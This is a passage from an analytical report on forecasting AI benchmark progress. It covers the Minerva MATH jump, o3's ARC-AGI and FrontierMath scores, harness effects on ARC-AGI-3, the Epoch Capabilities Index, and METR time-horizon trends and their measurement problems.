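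The proxy metric had the smallest error on five of the ten benchmarks, and its average error was less than half that of either alternative. This is encouraging, but all ten forecasts concern a single training run, so their errors may be related. The researchers also chose a different proxy for each benchmark, although they used only early results to do so. These benchmarks were fairly easy multiple-choice tests. On the harder reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxy but not accuracy, so they didn't test the conversion from proxy to accuracy, which is the step most likely to magnify errors. They also cite an earlier finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of the curves fitted to benchmark performance extrapolate reliably.

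### From model size to calendar time

These studies examine how performance changes with model size or training, while a leaderboard shows how the record score changes over time, so a jump in one need not appear as a jump in the other.

Suppose an ability goes from almost absent to almost complete as training compute grows tenfold. If the compute behind the best models grew fourfold a year, and developers released models frequently, the rise would take about 20 months and look like a steep slope on the leaderboard rather than a single step. If every developer skipped the model sizes in that range, the whole rise would appear in one release. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had such a gap, from 6.7 billion parameters to 175 billion.

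The size at which an ability appears also changes as training methods improve. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, performed near chance. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance on all 14, despite using less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and architectural differences may be responsible. A forecaster who assumed that these tasks required a model larger than GPT-3 would have predicted progress too late.

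The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring is the same whatever makes the steps more reliable. If a system goes from 90% to 95% reliability per step, its score on 20-step tasks roughly triples, whether the cause is a larger model, better training data or another year of work. Whatever the cause, a small benchmark can also keep showing a score of zero while reliability is rising.

Forecasters often can't check for hidden improvement, because most leaderboards publish only the final score and many developers don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to answers. When individual attempts are public, a forecaster can count how many steps the best systems get right before they fail. If that number is rising while the score stays at zero, predicting that the score will remain at zero is riskier than it appears from the score alone.

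## New methods, bigger budgets and changed test rules

Some jumps remain even after a forecaster accounts for the limits of the scale and all-or-nothing scoring. They happen because developers find a better method, use more computing power for each answer, focus more on a benchmark, or run the test under different rules. These changes often happen together, so a single record score can have several causes.

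### Minerva and the MATH benchmark

MATH consists of about 12,000 school mathematics problems. Until June 2022 the best published score was 6.9%. That month Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) reported in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* that Minerva, a language model they had built at Google, scored 50.3%, far more than forecasters had expected.

Minerva began as PaLM, a general language model Google had already trained in three sizes. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text with the formulas kept intact, about half from web pages and half from research papers. The model wrote out its working before each answer. For the record score, it attempted every problem 64 times and the researchers counted only its most common final answer, a method called majority voting.

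| Accuracy on MATH | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| With mathematical text (Minerva) | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| With mathematical text and majority voting | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

In the largest model, the mathematical text added 24.8 points and majority voting another 16.7. The effect of size is harder to isolate because it depends on the other two changes. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters added 7.3 points to PaLM, but 24.9 points to Minerva with majority voting. Size alone wasn't enough, since the smallest Minerva with majority voting scored almost three times as high as the largest PaLM, which had over 60 times as many parameters.

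The table doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the working, because PaLM presumably received the same prompt, with four worked solutions. But PaLM's 8.8% suggests that writing out the working did little without training on the mathematical text.

Majority voting works because there are many ways to answer a question incorrectly but usually only a few ways to answer it correctly. Suppose 22 of the 64 solutions reach the right answer, and the other 42 give ten different wrong answers, none of them more than 8 times. A single attempt is right 34% of the time, but the vote selects the right answer. The gain soon levels off. Lewkowycz and colleagues report that 64 solutions gave 97% of the accuracy they could get from a much larger number.

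The old record was also out of date. It came from a 2021 paper and was set by a version of GPT-2, a much older model. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, which OpenAI had already made public, it scored 19.1%. So about 12 of the 43 points in Minerva's jump were earlier progress missing from the published record.

Minerva's gain on GSM8k, a set of simpler word problems, was much smaller: 4.1 points, from 74.4% to 78.5%. The largest PaLM had set the previous record using majority voting over 40 solutions, so Minerva added only the training on mathematical text. A record is more likely to jump when the system that holds it lacks several methods that already work elsewhere, because one team can add them all at once.

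### o3 and the cost of an answer

Majority voting raises accuracy by making extra attempts at each problem. Reasoning models also use more computing power per answer, because they work through the problem at length. OpenAI announced one of these models, o3, on 20 December 2024, with large jumps on two benchmarks.

The first was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, reports testing a preview of o3 on 100 private tasks with two budgets.

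| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The dollar figures are approximate, so token counts are a steadier measure. ARC Prize had no official price for the preview model and twice recalculated the costs from the prices of other models.

The large-budget run used about 172 times as much computing power and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling. Most of the jump therefore came before the increase in computing power. ARC Prize argues, without an experiment to test it, that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these results. The large-budget run exceeded the public leaderboard's limit of $10,000 for a full run, so only the 75.7% score counted there.

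The jump was much larger for language models than for the best score by any method. Scores for GPT models had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, or about 1.25 points a year. At that rate, reaching 75.7% would have taken more than another 50 years. This trend leaves out OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which had already scored much higher than GPT-4o, as well as other kinds of systems. ARC Prize notes that simple brute-force search had reached up to 50% years before, and that a combination of many low-compute contest entries could score 81% on another private set of tasks.

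Training on similar puzzles may have helped too. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

The second jump was on FrontierMath, which had appeared a month earlier. The Decoder reported that OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3, up from a previous best of 2%. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, according to Dataconomy (2025). OpenAI's chief research officer had said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the company's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's.

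Epoch AI, quoted by BusinessGhana, said the gap may have arisen because OpenAI used better software around the model, more computing power, or a different set of problems, since one version of the benchmark had 180 problems and another had 290. According to ARC Prize, the released o3 was also a different model from the preview, and every version on sale used less computing power.

A forecast depends heavily on which score is used. The record rose by 23 points in about six weeks if the announced score counts, but by 8 points in about five months if the released model's score is used instead. Including the announced 25.2% can also hide later progress, because a new model that scored 20% under Epoch AI's conditions would double the released o3's score without setting a record.

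OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch AI did not explain OpenAI's access to the data when it announced the partnership. This is a reason to prefer the independent test, though it doesn't show that the access raised o3's score.

### ARC-AGI-2: models and the systems around them

ARC-AGI-2 has the same kind of puzzle as ARC-AGI-1 but is harder for AI. People can solve it without training, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the general public solved each task. The best AI score rose from about 3% in May 2025 to more than 90% in July 2026.

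Some of that rise came from better models. The rest came from systems that developers built around them to produce many attempts at a puzzle, then improve or choose among those attempts. ARC Prize (2025) describes one from the start-up Poetiq, in which a model writes, checks and revises a solution in a loop. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes another, which an independent researcher built from three companies' models. The table also uses a June 2025 list from ARC Prize and the Grok 4 result in The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

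| Date of report | Entry | Type | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Model | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | Model | about 16% | $2–4 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Model | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Model | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | System | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 at its highest effort | Model | 52.9% | $1.90 |
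| February 2026 | Land's system | System | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 cost almost the same per task, so the rise from 8.6% to 52.9% came from better models, not a bigger budget. By contrast, Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points at 38 times the cost, and Land's system scored 20 points more than GPT-5.2, the best model it uses, at about 20 times the cost.

Land's system produces up to 29 candidate solutions, using text descriptions of the grids, pictures of them and programs that the model writes. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the candidates and the reasoning behind them, then picks two. The system submits the two answers with the most support, since the benchmark allows two attempts. Majority voting would do worse because most candidates make the same mistake on the hardest puzzles. On the public tasks, the system solved 7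 more of the 167 test grids with the judges than it would have with a majority vote, and the judging accounted for 13% of the total cost.

Reported costs per task are imprecise. Land measured $19.69 per task on the public tasks, half the official figure, and attributes the difference mainly to failed requests to OpenAI's servers. Even in Land's cheaper run, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed.

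The record then appeared to rise by almost 12 points in nine days. ARC Prize announced Land's 72.9% on 3 February 2026, and a new version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reportedly reached 84.6% on 12 February. A line through those two scores rises by 1.3 points a day and passes 100% before the end of the month. But Land had submitted the system on 15 December, 50 days before the announcement. If the line starts from that date instead, it rises by 0.2 points a day and reaches 100% around the start of May.

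A forecaster could also have anticipated the 72.9% score. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported in late December that Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2, for less than $8 a task. Public scores can be too high because models may have seen the tasks in training, but the gap was small for Land's system, which scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the private ones.

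The advantage of these systems didn't last long. In early December, reaching 54% required Poetiq's software and about $31 a task. Within two months, GPT-5.2 came within about a point of that score on its own for $1.90 a task. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 later scored more than 90% at a negligible cost per task. ARC Prize had predicted that AI companies would build such improvements into their own products. An expensive system can therefore give an early indication of what a single model will soon do cheaply, although two or three cases are too few to estimate the delay.

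Attention from AI developers probably also contributed to the speed. By the end of 2025, the four largest American developers were all reporting ARC-AGI scores for their models. The benchmark's own contest is weaker evidence, because it drew about as many entries in 2025 as in 2024. The 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest worked under tight limits on computing power, and the best reached 24% for $0.20 a task.

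Developers may also have trained their models on many puzzles of this kind. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the test prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. It can't tell whether Google included the data on purpose, or how much the data raised the score.

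### One model, two harnesses

On ARC-AGI-3, a record could jump by 37 points without any change to the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features on the same day.

The two harnesses differ in what information they carry forward. The standard one kept only the notes Astra wrote. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7%, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the better score.

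On the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort setting. With the Provider Adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off than on the standard harness at full effort.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

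News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits its launch coverage made this comparison. The table shows how much the choice of harness changes the apparent gain.

| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness for both | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 points |
| Memory features for both | 38.3% (public games) | 99.9% | 61.6 points |
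| Standard for Sol, memory features for Astra | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 points |

The middle row is only approximate because Sol played the public games, which seem easier. Still, the two consistent comparisons give gains of 55 to 62 points, while the mixed one gives 92. Using log-odds makes the error worse because 99.9% is close to the ceiling. On that scale, the mixed comparison shows a gain of 9.4 units, compared with 3.0 on the standard harness.

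Mixing harnesses also distorts the record. On the standard harness, Astra raised the record by 32.5 points from Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Adding the 99.9% score to the same series more than doubles that increase and leaves almost no room for later records.

It isn't clear which harness gives the right score. The standard harness treats every company's model the same way, but it may understate what customers can do with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI trains them to keep their reasoning and uses both memory features in its own products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC's creator, François Chollet, accepts general settings available to every customer but not software designed for the benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between the two harnesses.

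Other models may have been similarly held back. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness, though it isn't clear that the test used the private games. If the claim is right, much of the apparent gap between Opus 5 and Astra comes from the test conditions, and a model from July 2026 could already almost clear the benchmark with that harness.

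### Why records often rise in small steps

Continuous growth was the most common shape in Ott and colleagues' survey, even though many things can cause a jump. This may be partly because of how researchers choose their goals. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, a short online post, argues that a team usually tries to beat the record and stops improving its system once it has.

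The post's example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. Current image-recognition networks would do much worse without it, but the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%. The ceiling can't explain the small gain, because a later system had an error rate below 1%. The author thinks the researchers stopped once they had a record. The rest of the technique's benefit would have appeared gradually, as other teams combined it with their own ideas.

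This mechanism smooths the trend in record scores in two ways. Small gains are worth publishing, so they fill the gaps between large ones. Researchers also tend to adopt an idea when it starts to improve results, which spreads its benefit over several records. The post offers only one worked example and its author wrote it quickly, so the explanation is plausible but not well tested. The author notes one exception, the residual network, which beat the old record by a wide margin.

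Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued more broadly in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds a very capable system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. If many people want the result, the slightly worse version is already valuable, so they have good reason to build it as soon as they can. On a benchmark, a score of 70% should therefore usually come after scores of 50% and 60%.

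ARC-AGI-2 fits this argument fairly well. Several other teams had published scores between 8.6% and 72.9% before Land's result, so a forecaster who checked the leaderboard every month would have seen a steep rise in several steps, while one who checked only in June 2025 and February 2026 would have seen a single jump of 64 percentage points.

### When the small steps are missing

These arguments hold only if enough people are trying to raise the score. In the comments on the post about incentives, one reader objects that extra small steps don't prevent large ones. Another argues that the first few innovations in a technology tend to be the most abrupt, as with the first aeroplanes that could fly more than a few kilometres. Erdil and Sevilla similarly found that early records on a benchmark bring larger gains than later ones.

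The simplest reason small improvements go unrecorded is that no one publishes scores for newer models. Nobody had published a full MATH score for OpenAI's latest public model, so the record stayed at 6.9% while models improved. A flat record on a neglected benchmark is therefore weak evidence that AI systems can't do better, because it may be flat only because no one has run the test recently.

A sudden rise in spending can also make scores jump past intermediate values. Companies may spend this much even when the answers alone don't justify the cost, because a record can be worth more to them than the answers. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task, so spending $4,560 per task on o3 may have made sense only as a demonstration.

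A developer can't repeat such a jump many times, because another 172-fold increase would have cost about $784,000 per task. About a year after o3's result, Land's system used a cheaper method to beat o3's best score on ARC-AGI-1, scoring 94.5% for $11.40 a task, one four-hundredth of o3's cost.

Finally, a laboratory can make progress in stages and publish only the last one. Suppose people had published a MATH score for each stage on the way to Minerva:

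| Stage | Score | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Old published record | 6.9% | |
| PaLM | 8.8% | 1.9 points |
| davinci-002 | 19.1% | 10.3 points |
| Minerva without majority voting | 33.6% | 14.5 points |
| Minerva with majority voting | 50.3% | 16.7 points |

The largest step would have been 16.7 points instead of 43.4. Progress would still have been fast, because Minerva scored 31 points higher than OpenAI's public model. But a forecaster would have had three warnings that the old trend no longer held, rather than none, as in the published record.

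## Whether combined capability measures follow a steadier trend

Forecasters can combine many benchmarks into one measure of capability to depend less on any single leaderboard, such as the neglected one for MATH. The two best-known combined measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete. Both rise more smoothly than most single benchmarks, but both began rising faster around 2024, so linear extrapolations from earlier data were soon too low.

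### Linking benchmarks through shared models

An average of raw scores would be misleading because models from different years are tested on different benchmarks. A 2026 model might average 40% on hard benchmarks and a less capable 2023 model 60% on easy ones. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem with their logistic formula, which predicts a score from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the difficulty of those benchmarks.

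Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the easy one and model Y scores 73%, so Y is one log-odds unit ahead. On the hard benchmark, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%, so Z is one unit ahead of Y. Z is therefore two units ahead of X, although they have no benchmark in common. The hard benchmark is also two units harder than the easy one.

Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues searched by computer for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models add few links. Even so, their data contain scores for less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

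The units are arbitrary, because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

A single number can't show that a model is unusually good or bad at one kind of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicts. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Google's Gemini models scored higher. Still, the combined number explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Some of this agreement arises because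 capability and time horizons have both risen over the years, but scores on the individual benchmarks have risen too.

### Turning the trend into a benchmark forecast

Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. To forecast a benchmark score, one adds the expected gain to the capability of today's best model and puts the result back into the formula. The table shows this calculation for a benchmark where the best model scores 26%.

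| Slope of the benchmark | Score now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 51% | 76% |
| 3 | 26% | 65% | 90% |
| 4 | 26% | 76% | 97% |

With a slope of 3, the 95% interval for the yearly gain gives a one-year forecast between 58% and 72%. Different slopes give a wider range, from 51% to 76%. A forecaster can estimate the slope if many models of known capability have been tested on the benchmark, but not if nearly all of them scored zero. For benchmarks that depend on a specialised skill, Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may work better.

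The yearly gain is less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median gain was 0.54 units per year, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They also checked whether developers had inflated the trend by focusing on the benchmarks they advertise. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on those benchmarks than on others, which is less than three months of progress, and chance could explain the difference.

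The choice of years matters more. Including models from before 2023 lowers the estimated gain to 0.42 units a year, which is outside the original interval. That interval was calculated for a single straight line, so it doesn't allow for a break in the trend.

### How averaging hides jumps

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in small steps. It has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, which amounts to only about 2 points during a typical seven-week lead.

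Averaging is one reason the steps are so small. Suppose a new model's capability is 2.65 as measured by each of nine benchmarks and 3.65 by a tenth. The tenth result is almost two years ahead of the trend, but the average of all ten is 2.75, only about two months ahead. A smooth index therefore doesn't make any one benchmark predictable, and a forecaster who converted this index back into a score for the tenth benchmark would be badly wrong.

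The choice of data also removes some jumps. Ho and colleagues mostly left out systems built for a particular benchmark, such as the many agents designed for SWE-bench Verified. An index built on these rules would leave out the purpose-built systems that raised the ARC-AGI-2 record by 20 points or more.

Averaging across benchmarks can't smooth out an advance that raises most scores at once. Reasoning models were such an advance, and every model that raised the capability record in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Even so, a line fitted to data up to September 2024 only slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Ho and colleagues chose that cutoff as the worst case because it fell just before reasoning models arrived, so the small error is encouraging.

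Forecasts made before the trend break would have been less accurate over a longer period. The best-fitting pair of lines rises by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 after that. Extending the first line past that date underestimates capability by 0.34 units after one year and 0.67 after two. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, if the forecast score was 50%, the actual score would have been 73% after one year or 88% after two.

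### Detecting a trend break

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how soon a forecaster could notice such a change. They invented models whose rate of improvement doubled on a known date, gave each one scores on a quarter of 30 benchmarks, and fitted two joined lines to the estimated capabilities. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months, or 10 to 15 models at their example's rate of about 60 new models a year.

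The method also raises many false alarms. When the simulated rate of progress never changed, it flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% with some combinations of noise and observation period. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate of progress has doubled, and the method always detects a real doubling, an alarm raises that probability only to 23%. On the real data, the fitted acceleration in April 2024 was 1.95-fold, just below the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues set for an alarm.

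Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a simpler rule for a single company. They measure the rate of improvement between its newest leading model and one released at least three months earlier, then divide it by the company's rate in a fixed earlier period. The fixed period matters because a moving baseline would hide a gradual acceleration. They count a ratio of at least 5 as dramatic acceleration.

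They applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That gain equals 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the 2024 rate of 16.4, so Mythos did not cross the threshold. Measured from Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 152 and came out only 61 days before Mythos, the ratio is 3.3.

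Short gaps make the rule unreliable. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, so the scores could be slightly wrong. If two scores were each off by a point in opposite directions, the 61-day ratio could range from 2.6 to 4.0, while the 134-day ratio would stay between 2.3 and 3.0. Mythos was ahead of the trend from Opus 4.6 by less than five months of progress at the earlier rate, which would be unremarkable for a new record on a single benchmark.

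Later models can show whether a large jump in scores was a one-off or part of a lasting change in slope. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published a report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos with no change in the rate. The newer unreleased models continued the faster rise, which favours a trend break.

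The estimate was 1.7 without those unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed much of what METR considered most useful. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

The public index for the whole industry doesn't clearly show the same change. But its rate of 14 points a year is an average since September 2024, which could hide a recent acceleration, and public leaderboards leave out unreleased models.

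### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in a unit that is easier to interpret. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR usually hires professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

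chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people take to do the task, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is Ho and colleagues' formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take, whereas Ho and colleagues infer a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores.

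A time horizon has no upper limit, so its trend doesn't have to flatten as a benchmark score does near 100%. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which implies a constant doubling time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's later *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's plot, and Ho and colleagues' 0.55 units a year also converts to about four months.

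These rates lead to very different forecasts. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and had a time horizon of about 4.9 hours in the October 2026 data described by Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast for November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times | 18 hours | 65 hours |
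| 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 times | 34 hours | 233 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 39 hours | 314 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 294 times | 84 hours | 1,440 hours |

After two years, the forecast from the fastest rate is 22 times the forecast from the slowest. The forecasts range from less than two 40-hour working weeks to 36. All four rates were defensible, so the choice of period matters far more here than how well any one line fits.

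The time horizons of the next two models on METR's chart fit the faster rates better. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. Its predicted time horizon was 6.3 hours at the slowest rate and 8.7 hours at the fastest, but METR's estimate was about 12 hours. For Mythos, the predictions were 7.9 and 13.9 hours, and the estimate was at least 16. This is a weak test of the fastest rate, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 alone ran from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. It is stronger evidence against the slowest rate, because both of that rate's predictions were only about half of METR's figures.

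### Why the fastest rate may not last

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

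This may explain part of the 89-day doubling time, because models crossed the easy stretch in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about 60 minutes, which is one doubling every 80 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time was 113 days. Each calculation relies on only two models with wide uncertainty intervals, but the result supports using a doubling time closer to four months when forecasting time horizons above an hour.

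*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for another reason. Developers have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Once this makes up a sizable fraction of the computing power they use, it can't keep growing so much faster than the total.

### Measurements above 16 hours

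METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The January version had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated.

When a model completes most of the longest tasks, its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, lies beyond most of the data. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of eight-hour tasks. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles, its time horizon is 21 hours. If the log-odds fall by 0.4 instead, the horizon is 35 hours. With 31 tasks, the 70% success rate also has a standard error of about 8 points, and an error of that size would move the 21-hour estimate to 14 or 35 hours.

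Analysis choices matter more as models improve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in fitting the curve used to estimate time horizons. Correcting it reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but affected earlier models less. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% reduction equals more than a month of progress.

In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The exponential trend is therefore best supported for tasks that a computer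 can mark.

### The case for a plateau

Some researchers think the exponential trend is the early part of an S-shaped curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so growth in hours would already have been slowing when they published the paper in February 2026. They call a plateau plausible but say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast.

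The curve still implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and this one is steepest in early June. METR originally estimated 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July, so the curve's value in early June was around 100 minutes. That puts the ceiling at roughly 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

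METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, added in December 2025, was 289 minutes, already above that ceiling. The paper's data didn't include Opus 4.5, because they ended with a model released a few days earlier. The estimate's uncertainty interval reached down to 110 minutes, so that result alone couldn't rule out the ceiling. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than three and a half times the ceiling, and the one for Mythos was almost five times. METR had changed its tasks by then, but the change raised its estimate for GPT-5 by only 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%, far too little to explain why the later estimates were so far above the ceiling.

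The logistic curve's good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their squared errors in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm, so a 50% error counts the same for a 2-minute horizon as for a 200-minute one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable. METR objects to logistic curves because, as with benchmark scores, the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

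Ge and colleagues' other model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. The basic capability curve is steepest in November 2024, and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Their product can look exponential for a long time, because reasoning speeds up as basic capability levels off. Growth then slows if no new method follows.

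This version allowed for the rapid growth of early 2026, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos don't refute it. The November update is some evidence against it, but under this version growth would slow only gradually after June, so five months may be too short to tell. It is also a reason to be cautious about any doubling time, because if past growth depended on new methods arriving one after another, a long exponential trend doesn't guarantee that the next method will arrive in time.

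### Changing tests and reliance on one source

A combined measure can also change when its makers update the tests. When METR moved from its original tasks to the January 2026 version, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A forecaster who compared GPT-5's new result with an older model's original one would have mistaken the 55% increase for progress, equivalent to two and a half months at a doubling time of four months.

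*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the two versions using the seven models with results on both. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so multiplying the old figures by a constant wouldn't make the two versions match. The doubling time since 2024 fell by a similar factor, from 109 days on the old version to 89 on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

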